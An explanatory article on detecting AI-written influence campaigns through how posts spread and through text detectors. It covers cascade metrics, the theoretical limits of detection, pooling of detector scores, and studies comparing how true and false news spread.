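# Detecting AI-written disinformation campaigns from how posts spread

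## What a record of spread contains, and three questions it may be asked

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Governments, political groups and commercial firms run campaigns of it on social media, usually through many accounts that hide their common operator, and some now use large language models to write the posts. Investigators can look for such campaigns by examining the wording of posts or by studying how they spread, including who passed them on, when, and which accounts repeatedly appear together. Researchers worked on the second approach for years as a way to tell false rumours from true ones, a rumour being any claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. Language models have made this approach more appealing because they can phrase one message in many fluent ways, but accounts still have to post it and others have to share it.

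The spread of one tweet in 2011 is a small, well-documented example of the raw material. At 10:24 pm on 1 May, Keith Urbahn, chief of staff to the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, tweeted that "a reputable person" had told him of Osama bin Laden's killing. Urbahn had 1,016 followers, and President Obama did not confirm the news for another hour. *Breaking Bin Laden*, an analysis by the startup SocialFlow of 14.8 million tweets and links from that evening, reproduces seven of the posts that passed the message on.

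People who reshared a post in 2011 often copied it and typed the name of the person they got it from, so we can trace the sources of these seven posts. Five of them credit Urbahn directly: @JakeSherman, @brianstelter, @fgbm27, @noahovernight and @ebvrNOS. @ByronTau credits Sherman. @nickmcclellan credits @daveweigel, who had credited Urbahn, so we include Weigel too, although SocialFlow's list omits his post. A diffusion tree shows each account as a dot (a node), with a line from each reshare to the post that led to it. Here Urbahn is the root, six accounts are one step below him, and two are a step below that. The original post and all the reshares that descend from it form a cascade. These nine nodes are a small part of the real cascade, which had thousands. Sources are seldom this easy to trace, because platform data often hide who reshared from whom.

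### Measuring the tree

The size of a tree is its number of nodes, here 9. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain down from the root, here 2. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of nodes at any one level, here 6.

Those three numbers leave out something about overall shape. Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, contrast a wedding invitation with a secret. The couple send the invitation to every guest and the guests forward it to nobody, which gives a star. Each keeper of the secret tells one confidant, which gives a chain. To place a tree between these extremes, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed the average distance between all pairs of nodes, where distance means the number of lines on the path from one to the other:

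ν(T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of nodes and dᵢⱼ is the distance between nodes i and j. The double sum counts every pair twice, so by hand it is easier to add each pair's distance once and divide by the number of pairs, which is 21 for seven nodes.

In a seven-node star, the centre is at distance 1 from each of the 6 other nodes, and the remaining 15 pairs are at distance 2. The sum is 6×1 + 15×2 = 36, and 36/21 = 1.71. In a seven-node chain, 6 pairs are neighbours, 5 are two steps apart, and so on down to the two ends, which are 6 steps apart. The sum is 6×1 + 5×2 + 4×3 + 3×4 + 2×5 + 1×6 = 56, and 56/21 = 2.67. Without @noahovernight and @ebvrNOS, Urbahn's tree has seven nodes, with 6 pairs at distance 1, 8 at distance 2, 6 at distance 3 and 1 at distance 4, for a sum of 44.

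| Seven-node tree | Depth | Maximum breadth | Sum of distances | Structural virality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1.71 |
| Urbahn's tree, trimmed | 2 | 4 | 44 | 2.10 |
| Chain | 6 | 1 | 56 | 2.67 |

The range is narrow only because the trees are small. A star of n nodes has a structural virality of 2(n − 1)/n, which approaches 2 as n grows, while a chain has one of (n + 1)/3. At 200 nodes, the star scores 1.99 and the chain 67. Comparing the structural virality of a small tree with that of a large one is therefore risky.

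Goel and colleagues point out that depth can mislead, because one stray chain hanging off a huge broadcast makes the whole tree look deep. Averaging every node's distance from the root fixes that problem but also misleads when a post travels down a long path before reaching someone with a large audience. Structural virality gives a high score to two stars joined by a long path, though nobody would call that pattern viral. The score also does not depend on which node is the root, a weakness that *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) aims to fix. Suppose an unknown account posts something, one celebrity reshares it, and five fans reshare the celebrity. That tree scores 1.71, the same as if the celebrity had written the post and the other six accounts had reshared it. The difference matters a good deal to anyone looking for the obscure accounts that start a story.

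Most trees are too small to have a meaningful shape. Among roughly a billion diffusion events on Twitter, Goel and colleagues found an average size of 1.3, and only about one tree in 4,000 reached 100 nodes. Popular posts produce much larger trees. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed thousands of posts on X (formerly Twitter) to which users had attached fact-checking notes. These posts averaged 1,975 reposts, a maximum breadth of 1,388, a depth of about 16 and a structural virality of 5.95. So even in these trees, most resharing happened at a single level, though some chains were long.

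The simplest measurements from clock times are the time to the first reshare and the number of reshares per hour. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) also lists the time a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth, and *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2022) uses cascade lifetime, the gap between the original post and the last reshare. In the nine-node fragment, the first reshare came within the same minute, the tree reached depth 2 a minute later, and the lifetime was seven minutes. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. More than 80 people reposted Urbahn in the first minute, equivalent to more than 4,800 an hour, but that pace did not last. In a follow-up covering 75 minutes of reactions, SocialFlow found that a quarter of them had arrived in the first six minutes.

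### False, machine-written, coordinated

A detector built on such measurements could try to answer any of three questions, which are often confused: whether a claim is false, whether a machine wrote the text, and whether the accounts pushing it act together. The first question is about a claim, so every cascade that carries the claim gets the same label. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral labelled their Twitter cascades this way in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations. The second question is about a text, and the third is about a set of accounts, so a single post is not enough to establish coordination.

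Urbahn's post was true, a person wrote it, and nothing suggests that a campaign directed its spread, so the spread was organic. But at 10:25 the post was still an unverified claim from a little-known account, and it was spreading so fast that a detector for sudden growth would have flagged it.

Coordinated accounts can spread true stories. NPR's *Russian Influence Campaign Sought To Exploit Americans' Trust In Local News* (2018) identified 48 Twitter accounts, with names like @MilwaukeeVoice, that the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran as imitation local news outlets. They posted real local headlines to build a readership for some later use. As far as NPR could tell, they never posted misinformation, so a fact-checker would have passed every post.

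Now put a language model into the same arrangement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Likely fake personas posted the comments on X beside links to legitimate news stories about power prices. The text was machine-written and the accounts were deceptive, but the linked stories were sound and the complaint was one that plenty of Americans already held. In the same investigation OpenAI came across a related group of accounts with nearly the opposite profile. They claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked, which was false, and none of them appeared to have used OpenAI's models for the text. (Another company's model may have written it. OpenAI can check only its own.)

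People also spread falsehoods without a campaign or a chatbot. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, give the example of a conspiracist who promotes pseudo-science under their own name. If followers believe the claim and pass it on, a falsehood spreads organically. If the conspiracist believes it too, it is not disinformation, because nobody intends to deceive. Honest people also use AI. Someone who writes English poorly might ask a chatbot to word a warning about a closed bridge, and the neighbours might share it widely. A perfect detector of AI text would correctly flag that post, but it would be wrong to treat the flag as a sign of disinformation.

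Malkamäki and colleagues propose assessing content, actors and coordination separately, and then asking whether those responsible disclose what they are doing. Their table of combinations includes social bots that amplify sound public health information, which they rate as unlikely to be strategic manipulation. Their question about actors is whether an account is what it appears to be. This is different from who or what wrote its posts, since a paid troll's account can be deceptive even if the troll types every word by hand.

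Evidence for one label, such as "spread by bots", can be close to useless for another, such as "false". Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots accelerated true and false news at the same rate, so the presence of bots in their data would have helped little in telling the two apart.

### Methods that use the cascade and methods that ignore the words

People also confuse propagation-based detection methods with content-agnostic ones. A propagation-based method judges a post from its cascade, while a content-agnostic method works without using words or images. Many propagation-based methods use a great deal of content. *A Survey on False Information Detection* (Xie and Wang, 2025) describes a standard set-up in which the input consists of the posts, the links between them, and the text of every post, including comments and reposts.

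One example is a post on the Chinese platform Weibo claiming severe flooding in the city of Yichang. Local users replied that they saw only minor waterlogging and called for someone to check the facts. Such replies give a classifier eyewitness testimony, which very likely helps if the replies are sincere. But an operator with a language model can write fake replies as easily as posts.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, stripped their cascades of text, times and user identities, leaving only the tree and, in some versions, a coarse count of how many accounts each user followed. They argue that one person can reword a post or open a new account, but changing the shape of a cascade takes concerted action by many users. This is less reassuring about a coordinated campaign than about a lone liar, because a campaign consists of concerted action across many accounts.

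A method can also be content-agnostic without using cascades. For example, it might look for accounts that repost the same items within seconds of each other, week after week. *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and structure of users' actions are steadier signals than their messages. Its argument is more about how accounts behave over time than about the cascade from any one post.

### One cascade and a whole campaign

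A claim usually travels in more than one cascade. If ten people post a rumour independently and nobody reshares the posts, Vosoughi and colleagues count ten cascades of size one. The bin Laden rumour gained a second cascade when a CBS News producer posted a separate confirmation eight minutes after Urbahn, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2012) note in *Breaking News on Twitter*. In their sample of tweets from before the television networks had the story, users mentioned the producer 3,370 times and Urbahn 1,177 times. Someone studying only Urbahn's cascade would have missed the larger part of the conversation. Brian Stelter, a *New York Times* reporter, reposted both messages, a link that appears only in a record covering both cascades.

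Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to two Chinese operations drew little or no visible engagement. A post that nobody reshares has size 1 and depth 0, and its structural virality is undefined because there are no pairs to average. These measures can't distinguish one such post from another, so detecting an operation from such posts requires comparing accounts. Accounts from both the tariff campaign and the false data-leak campaign quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours of each other. All of these accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

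A successful post can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An analyst who judged the whole campaign by the shape of one cascade that took off would mostly be measuring the follower count of the account behind it.

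### What a detector's score means

Detectors usually give each case a score, and researchers often summarise their performance by AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a campaign account, higher than a randomly chosen negative case, such as an ordinary account. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

To act on the scores, a platform must choose a cut-off and flag everything above it. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The rest are false positives, which are ordinary posts or people flagged by mistake. Unlike AUC, precision depends heavily on how rare the target is.

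Suppose 100 cascades out of 10,000 belong to a campaign. A detector flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged cascades belong to the campaign, a precision of 15%. On a test set of 5,000 campaign cascades and 5,000 ordinary ones, the same detector with the same cut-off would flag 4,500 of the first group and 250 of the second, a precision of 95%. Its AUC is the same in both cases. Balanced test sets are common in this field. Weibo22, one of the datasets that Xie and Wang describe, contains 2,087 rumours and 2,087 non-rumours.

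Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can also mislead. Only 14% of the cascades in the data that Rosenfeld and colleagues used are true rumours, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 86% of the time.

It is also hard to tell how much apparent coordination would arise by chance. Thousands of people post about the same match or verdict within minutes, using the same hashtag, without anyone organising them. Methods that sort accounts into clusters will return clusters whether or not the accounts are coordinated. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, under which a detected group counts as evidence only if ordinary patterns of activity, and the coincidences they generate, cannot explain the whole signal.

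## How well machine-written posts can be recognised from their text

Text detectors, which use wording to estimate whether a machine wrote something, do badly on a single short post, and a theorem explains why. They do much better with many posts from the same writer, and campaigns produce a lot of posts. The case for studying spread often starts from the premise that language models write so well that these detectors are failing or soon will, which is about half right.

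*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023) reviews the main kinds of detector. The simplest measure how predictable the words are, since language models tend to produce likely ones. DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes many small changes to a passage and checks whether they lower the probability a language model assigns to it. For machine-written text they usually do, because the original wording was already close to the most probable wording for the model. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Many adapt RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that researchers use to classify text.

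Unlike methods that analyse only finished text, watermarking starts when the model writes the text. The developer splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, changes the split according to the preceding words, and makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program with the lists can check whether green words appear more often than expected by chance. This needs the developer's help, and an operator running a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

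### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that holds for any text detector, however good. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine writing. Take any property a text might have, such as containing a semicolon, and compare the share of machine texts that have it with the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest gap between the two shares for any property at all, including very complicated ones. It is 0 if machines write exactly as people do and 1 if no text could have come from both. The limit is

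AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing.

An example of the case most favourable to the detector makes the formula easier to believe. Suppose that one machine post in five contains something no person would write, one human post in five contains something no machine would write, and the rest are indistinguishable. The detector is given one post of each kind and must identify which is machine-written. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both posts come from the indistinguishable group and the detector can only guess. Otherwise, at least one post can be identified, which also identifies the other. The detector is therefore right with probability 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

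Real differences are probably fainter than that, which makes detection harder. Suppose all posts come in three styles, which people use 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and machines use 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is still 0.2, but the best possible detector has an AUC of only 0.63.

The inequality behind the theorem is more useful to a platform than the theorem itself. The share of machine posts a detector catches is at most the share of human posts it wrongly flags plus TV. If TV is 0.2 and the platform accepts wrongly flagging 5% of human posts, it can catch at most 25% of machine posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, it flags at most 25 of them along with 495 human posts, so its precision is at most about 5%.

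The theorem doesn't establish whether the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to, and found support for this on toy data and on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their reasoning is sound for a model that only learns to predict human text, since a perfect predictor would write just as people do. But developers now train their models further to be helpful and polite, which can make the writing less like the average person's even as it improves. For example, a chatbot that never misspells anything is, in that respect, easier to spot than one that sometimes does. Chakraborty and colleagues add that human writing is so varied that a model would have great difficulty matching it exactly.

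Operators can change a chatbot's default style by asking for slang and typing errors, or by pasting in a real user's posts and asking for more like them. Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI tested detectors in 2026 and found that they rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors (listed in the references of *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, 2026). How much machine-written posts differ from human ones therefore depends on the prompt and the operator's effort as well as on the model. A better model may help the operator mainly by imitating more faithfully when asked.

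### From one post to hundreds

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the ceiling for a single text but think it too pessimistic for many practical cases. Someone who suspects a Twitter account of being a bot can read all its posts, and small differences add up. If the posts are independent draws from one source, the number needed to reach a given AUC grows as

n ∝ (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of posts needed. The table shows this number alongside the limits for a single post. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the formula, so the last column assumes it is 1, and only the ratios between that column's values mean much.

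| TV | Highest AUC for one post | Most machine posts caught when 5% of human posts are flagged | Posts needed for an AUC of 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 55% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 25% | 115 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 15% | 461 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 10% | 1,842 |

Real campaigns can produce numbers like these. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that worked to influence the 2024 US election and produced over 130,000 posts, or about 190 per account. With 190 posts per account, the weak detector from above, which flags 5% of human posts and 25% of machine posts, would flag 9 or 10 posts from a typical human account and 47 or 48 from a typical machine account. If we accused every account with 25 flags or more, we would catch nearly all the machine accounts and wrongly accuse about one human account in 100,000, even though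 the detector is close to useless on single posts.

This calculation assumes that a detector's mistakes are random, and they probably aren't. Detectors mistake some people's writing style for a machine's. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues titled "GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers". If the detector flags 25% of one person's posts, collecting more of them makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Suppose that 1% of human accounts are like this, in a population of 100,000 accounts that includes the 686 from the Clemson network. The method would then wrongly flag nearly 1,000 human accounts, and its precision would fall to about 41%. Lee's finding that detectors rarely flag human writing doesn't rule this out, because the average rate can be low even if detectors repeatedly flag a few people.

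Machine posts aren't independent of each other either. An operator may generate 25 variations on one talking point, and the 25th adds little information to the first 24. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by dividing the texts into groups, each with a dependence strength ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the earlier texts in the group fully determine what to expect of the next. With a total variation distance of 0.1 and the formula's constant again set to 1, a campaign of 500 posts in 20 groups of 25 is just large enough to detect if ρ = 0, since detection then requires about 460 posts. If ρ = 0.5, detection is still possible in theory but requires about 3,900 posts, far more than the campaign produces.

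Repetition can also help investigators who look for it directly. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) searches the output of an AI-driven influence campaign for repeated text and leaked fragments of the operator's prompts, and uses both to reconstruct how the campaign generated its material. A leaked prompt is close to the ideal case of text that no person would write. If one machine-written post in five contained such a fragment, a sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one, and 20 is far fewer than the 115 posts in the table. But a careful operator can search for these fragments and delete them, which is much easier than removing a faint statistical difference from every sentence.

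The theorem also assumes that we know which posts come from the same source. An operator who spreads 190 posts over 190 accounts defeats any method that pools posts by account. The investigator then needs some other reason to group the posts before the text detector becomes useful.

### Tests on real text

To test their theory, Chakraborty and colleagues had language models continue 500 passages from news articles and 500 from Wikipedia paragraphs, starting from the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. Ready-made detectors, including two from OpenAI, scored an AUC of around 0.5 on the shortest sequences, which is no better than guessing, and around 0.9 as the text grew longer. Posts on X are usually closer in length to the shortest sequences.

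In another experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. This gain seems too large to come from pooling alone, since averaging two independent scores should raise an AUC of 0.73 to only about 0.81 if the scores follow bell curves. Pairing texts also creates many more training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

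Paraphrasing makes machine-written text harder to detect. In one study, running the text through a program that rewords it reduced detection performance by roughly 15%, though longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones. Sadasivan and colleagues built their own paraphraser and used it to evade trained classifiers, watermark detectors and methods like DetectGPT. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they also show that an attacker can infer a watermark's hidden pattern without access to the detector's workings and then produce human-written text that the detector flags as AI, which a campaign could use to discredit a real critic.

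These experiments tested news and encyclopaedia prose, and the models that generated the text, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, are now several generations old. The results are therefore poor evidence of the error rate to expect on current posts, though they remain good evidence about the effects of length and pooling.

How well a trained detector works also depends on which models generated its training examples. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of X during the 2024 US election, started from an existing method that fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,000 election-related claims written by people and by three open models, Llama, Falcon and Mistral. This training data left out the models most people use, so the researchers added text from GPT, Claude and Gemini and retrained the detector. Anyone who relies on such a detector has to keep retraining it on text from additional models, while a campaign's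 operator can switch models in an afternoon.

Published results vary widely. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 215 papers from 2019 to 2024. Some reported detection accuracy above 98%, while others found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks and measure different things. Neither gives the share of real people wrongly flagged. The review also identifies detection across languages as a critical gap, which matters because influence operations work in many languages.

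Assessments of detection outside the laboratory are more pessimistic. An article carried by Kiowa County Press, *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, stated that the best detectors of the time could not distinguish AI-enabled bots from human accounts on social media. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) still call automated detection unreliable, especially for short or deliberately disguised text, and put people's accuracy at 50 to 52%. They take both claims from earlier work and say their own simulations confirm them, but the evidence they point to is that language models correctly label which side of a debate a post takes. That does not show whether a post can be recognised as machine-written.

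### Pooling scores across a stream

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE on 25 November, is the most direct attempt to use weak text detectors against campaigns. Grimme objects that most work tests whether a single message is AI-generated and ignores the links in time and context between messages. The paper proposes a way to find "artificial micro-campaigns" by combining many uncertain detection results.

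Grimme planted messages written by GPT in streams of real posts, so it was known which messages were artificial. Several detectors scored each message, and one based on RoBERTa did best. Grimme then pooled the scores by user, by time and by topic to find where apparently artificial messages were concentrated. In the planted scenarios, the method recovered clear campaign patterns.

Pooling by user, time and topic makes sense because an operator can easily evade any one of them. Throwaway accounts defeat pooling by user, but if they all post in the same hour, pooling by time reveals them. If they post slowly over a month, pooling by topic may still reveal them.

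Even a weak detector can reveal a campaign that posts enough machine-written text at once. Suppose the detector flags 5% of human posts and 25% of machine posts. In an hour with 2,000 human posts and 200 campaign posts, it would flag about 150. If all 2,200 posts were human, we would expect 110 flags, give or take about 10, so the campaign stands out by almost four standard deviations. If the campaign adds only 20 posts, the detector flags about 105 where we would expect 101, a difference too small to notice. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from Grimme's university, Münster, also found by experiment that unreliable classifiers can reveal campaigns that spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

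So the planted tests are evidence that pooling finds machine-written campaigns that post in bulk. They are weaker evidence that it would find a campaign that posts slowly, or one whose model writes unlike the one that produced the planted messages. Using a real stream as background can also make a detector look less accurate than it is, because if some of the real posts are already machine-written, correctly flagging them counts as a mistake.

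### When nobody knows who wrote the posts

Grimme then applied the method to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election and reported that both machine-written content and signs of coordination grew, whether the scores were pooled by user, by time or by topic. These posts have no labels showing which were AI-generated, so the finding depends on the assumption that the detector's error rate on them is about the same as in the controlled tests.

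Small changes in the rate at which a detector wrongly flags human posts can greatly change the estimated share of machine-written posts. If a detector catches 80% of machine posts, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 8% of all posts in an election stream, then the machine-written share p satisfies 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.08, so p is 4%. If the detector in fact wrongly flags 3% of human posts on this subject, p is 6.5%. If it wrongly flags 8%, p is zero and every flag could be a mistake.

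Estimates of how much the machine-written share has changed are somewhat more reliable than estimates of the share itself, because a constant error cancels out when we compare one month with another. But the error may not be constant. Parties, newsrooms and advocacy groups probably post more as an election approaches, and a detector may wrongly flag their polished, formulaic announcements as machine-written. In the example, suppose the share of flagged posts rises from 8% to 11%. The machine-written share may have doubled from 4% to 8%, or it may have stayed at 4% while the rate of false alarms rose from 5% to 8%.

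Posts from before chatbots can be used to partly check a text detector. *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment* (2025) uses 970,919 tweets about Donald Trump from the 2020 election as a baseline of human writing and compares them with 20,000 tweets from the weeks around the 2024 vote. Running a detector over the 2020 tweets would give a decent estimate of how often it flags real people talking about politics, though not a perfect one, since the subjects and users had changed by 2024. A stronger test would be to check whether the detector ranks accounts that investigators have identified by other means, such as the Clemson network, above ordinary users.

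Grimme's finding that AI content increased is plausible, because many people took up these tools between 2022 and 2024. The finding about coordination needs more support. A cluster of apparently machine-written posts on a new topic could come from one operator, or from hundreds of strangers who watched the same debate and asked a chatbot to polish their opinions. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* raised the same problem with shared timing and hashtags, and adding a text score does not solve it.

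### What a perfect detector would leave open

Even a perfect text detector would flag honest people, such as someone who asked a chatbot to word a warning about a closed bridge. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* reports that election campaigns increasingly use these tools too, often without disclosing it. Voters may well object to that, and people have many other reasons to want to know who wrote a text. Tewari (2025), in *How can you tell if AI wrote something*, mentions teachers who want to know whether students understand their own essays, and consumers who wonder about an advertisement.

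As more people use AI to write honest posts, machine authorship becomes weaker evidence of deception, even with a perfect detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from a deceptive campaign that writes everything with AI. If 1% of the other 9,900 posts are also machine-written, the detector flags 199 posts, and about half belong to the campaign. If 10% of the other posts are machine-written, the campaign's share of the flagged posts falls to 9%, and at 30% it falls to 3%. Improving the detector cannot prevent this decline, which threatens the usefulness of text detection at least as much as better generators do.

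It therefore seems wiser to look for coordination first and check the text afterwards. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the run-up to the 2024 US election, identified sets of coordinated accounts from their behaviour and then ran a detector for AI-written text on their posts. A detector error at that stage gives a wrong idea of which tools the network used, but it doesn't make a suspect of an ordinary person who used a chatbot.

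## Do true and false stories spread differently?

On Twitter, false stories attracted more reshares than true ones. The other differences in how they spread mostly disappear when we compare true and false cascades of the same size. That comparison relies on trees of who reshared from whom, which are partly guesswork. These findings all come from one dataset, which Vosoughi and colleagues assembled for their 2018 study and two other teams later reanalysed.

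### How the cascades got their labels

Vosoughi and colleagues began by collecting rumours that six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had investigated. They put each verdict on a scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true), counting 1 and 2 as false, 3 as mixed, and 4 and 5 as true. When two organisations had checked the same rumour, they agreed at least 95% of the time, and one never rated a rumour true when the other rated it false.

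Twitter users often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check. To find the rumours, the team searched the platform's complete archive for such replies and treated the tweet above each one as an instance of the rumour. Software compared each tweet with the fact-check's headline and discarded poor matches, and people inspected the uncertain ones. The team then added other tweets with the same text, picture or link. This produced about 126,000 cascades from 2,448 rumours. Of these cascades, 82,605 were false, 24,409 were true and the rest were mixed.

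"True news" in this dataset therefore means only claims that were doubtful enough to attract a fact-checker and turned out to be right. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, fewer than the thousands who passed on Keith Urbahn's tweet about bin Laden. To test whether the fact-checkers' choices had skewed the results, the team had three students check 169 other rumours, which covered 13,240 cascades. The same differences appeared, though the sample of rumours was small.

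### Farther, faster and deeper

False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. False cascades were also broader and had higher structural virality.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true ones, so influential accounts can't explain why false stories spread more. After allowing for such characteristics, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a retweet were 1.7 times as high for a false story as for a true one. They suspect novelty is part of the reason. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the replies to them expressed more surprise.

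The figures for speed are less reliable than they look. The average time for true cascades to reach 1,500 users includes only those that got that big, and the largest had 1,649 users, so probably few contributed. Probably few contributed to the figure for depth 10 either, since the deepest true cascade had a depth of 12.

Most cascades were much smaller than these. Only 39% of the false posts and 25% of the true ones got at least one retweet. The team summarised each comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For size, this is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of false cascades above the cut-off and the share of true ones. The distance was 0.134 for size, depth and breadth alike, which is also the gap between 39% and 25% before rounding. By this measure, true and false stories differ most in whether anyone retweets them at all.

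A story's subject mattered more than its truth. This table shows the share of posts with at least one retweet, calculated from counts in the study's supplement.

| Subject | False | True |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 63% | 37% |
| Everything else | 26% | 18% |

True political claims were more likely to get a retweet than false claims about any other topic. A detector that treated resharing as a sign of falsehood would therefore largely flag political claims, including true ones.

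### What bots contributed

For their main analysis, Vosoughi and colleagues removed the accounts that a program called BotOrNot rated as probably automated, about 13% of the total. They then put these accounts back to measure their effect. Removing the bots cut the average size of cascades, on a logarithmic scale, by 24% for true stories and 26% for false ones, and cut the average depth by 21% for both. Because bots had enlarged true and false cascades by nearly the same proportion, the team concluded that false stories spread further because of people.

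The gap between true and false stories depends somewhat on how strictly the program identifies bots. With every account included, the share of posts with at least one retweet was 16 percentage points higher for false stories than for true ones. Removing probable bots at the standard setting reduced the gap to 13 points. A stricter setting, which classed 27% of accounts as bots, reduced it to about 5 points. An even stricter one gave 6 points, but it classed 54% of accounts as bots, which is very unlikely to be right. The team reports that the differences remain at every setting. However, either the stricter settings removed many highly active people, or the standard one missed bots that mainly spread falsehoods, and the counts can't show which.

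A finding about bots also can't be assumed to hold for coordinated campaigns. BotOrNot detects automation, so hired people who type their own posts may well pass as ordinary users, even if they all work in one office. The data also end in 2016, years before a campaign could have had a chatbot write its posts.

According to the supplement, a single account started 4,717 of the false cascades, about 6% of the total, and BotOrNot did not flag it as a bot. We can't tell whether the account belonged to a campaign. But the pattern is visible only if you count cascades by account, since any one of the 4,717 could look ordinary.

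### Comparing cascades of the same size

A large cascade can be deeper or broader than a small one. A tree of three nodes, for instance, can't have a depth above 2. Johan Ugander of Stanford University makes the general point in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a story needs breadth, depth or some of each to win a large audience. False cascades were larger, so they would look deeper and broader even if truth had no effect on shape.

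Suppose that small cascades have an average depth of 2 and large ones 6, whether the story is true or false. If 10 of 100 true cascades and 120 of 400 false ones are large, the average depth is 2.4 for true stories and 3.2 for false ones, even though true and false cascades of the same size have the same average depth.

*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) removed this effect from the Twitter data. A presentation of the same title by Orozco Camacho describes the procedure, which pairs each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size and drops any cascades left without a partner. The two remaining groups have identical sizes, so size cannot explain any difference in depth, breadth or structural virality. In the example, the 100 matched false cascades would include 10 large ones and have an average depth of 2.4,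 the same as the true cascades.

In the real data, too, the differences almost vanished. Juul and Ugander conclude that the larger size of false cascades explains almost all of the reported structural differences. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from their diffusion patterns alone.

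Real differences in shape can remain after cascades are matched by size, at least when they are big enough. Juul and Ugander also applied this method to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions that Goel and colleagues had collected from Twitter. Goel and colleagues had found that petition cascades were deeper and more viral than the rest. The differences between these kinds of content persisted when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of equal size.

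### Why infectiousness changes size and leaves shape alone

A simple model of contagion shows how the reshare cascades of two kinds of story can differ in size without differing in shape. Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* uses models from epidemiology in which the only adjustable quantity is R₀, the average number of new cases that each case produces. If we apply such a model to reshares, each account that has shared a post stays active for a while, during which other people may reshare from it, and then goes quiet. The next event in the cascade is either a new reshare, with probability R₀/(1 + R₀), or an account going quiet.

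In a cascade that ends with exactly three nodes, the first reshare must have come from the root. The second came from either the root, which gives a star, or the first resharer, which gives a chain. The model treats all active accounts alike, so these are equally likely, and half of these cascades are stars and half are chains whatever the value of R₀. R₀ does affect how many cascades reach at least three nodes, which is about 19% when R₀ = 0.5 and about 31% when R₀ = 0.8.

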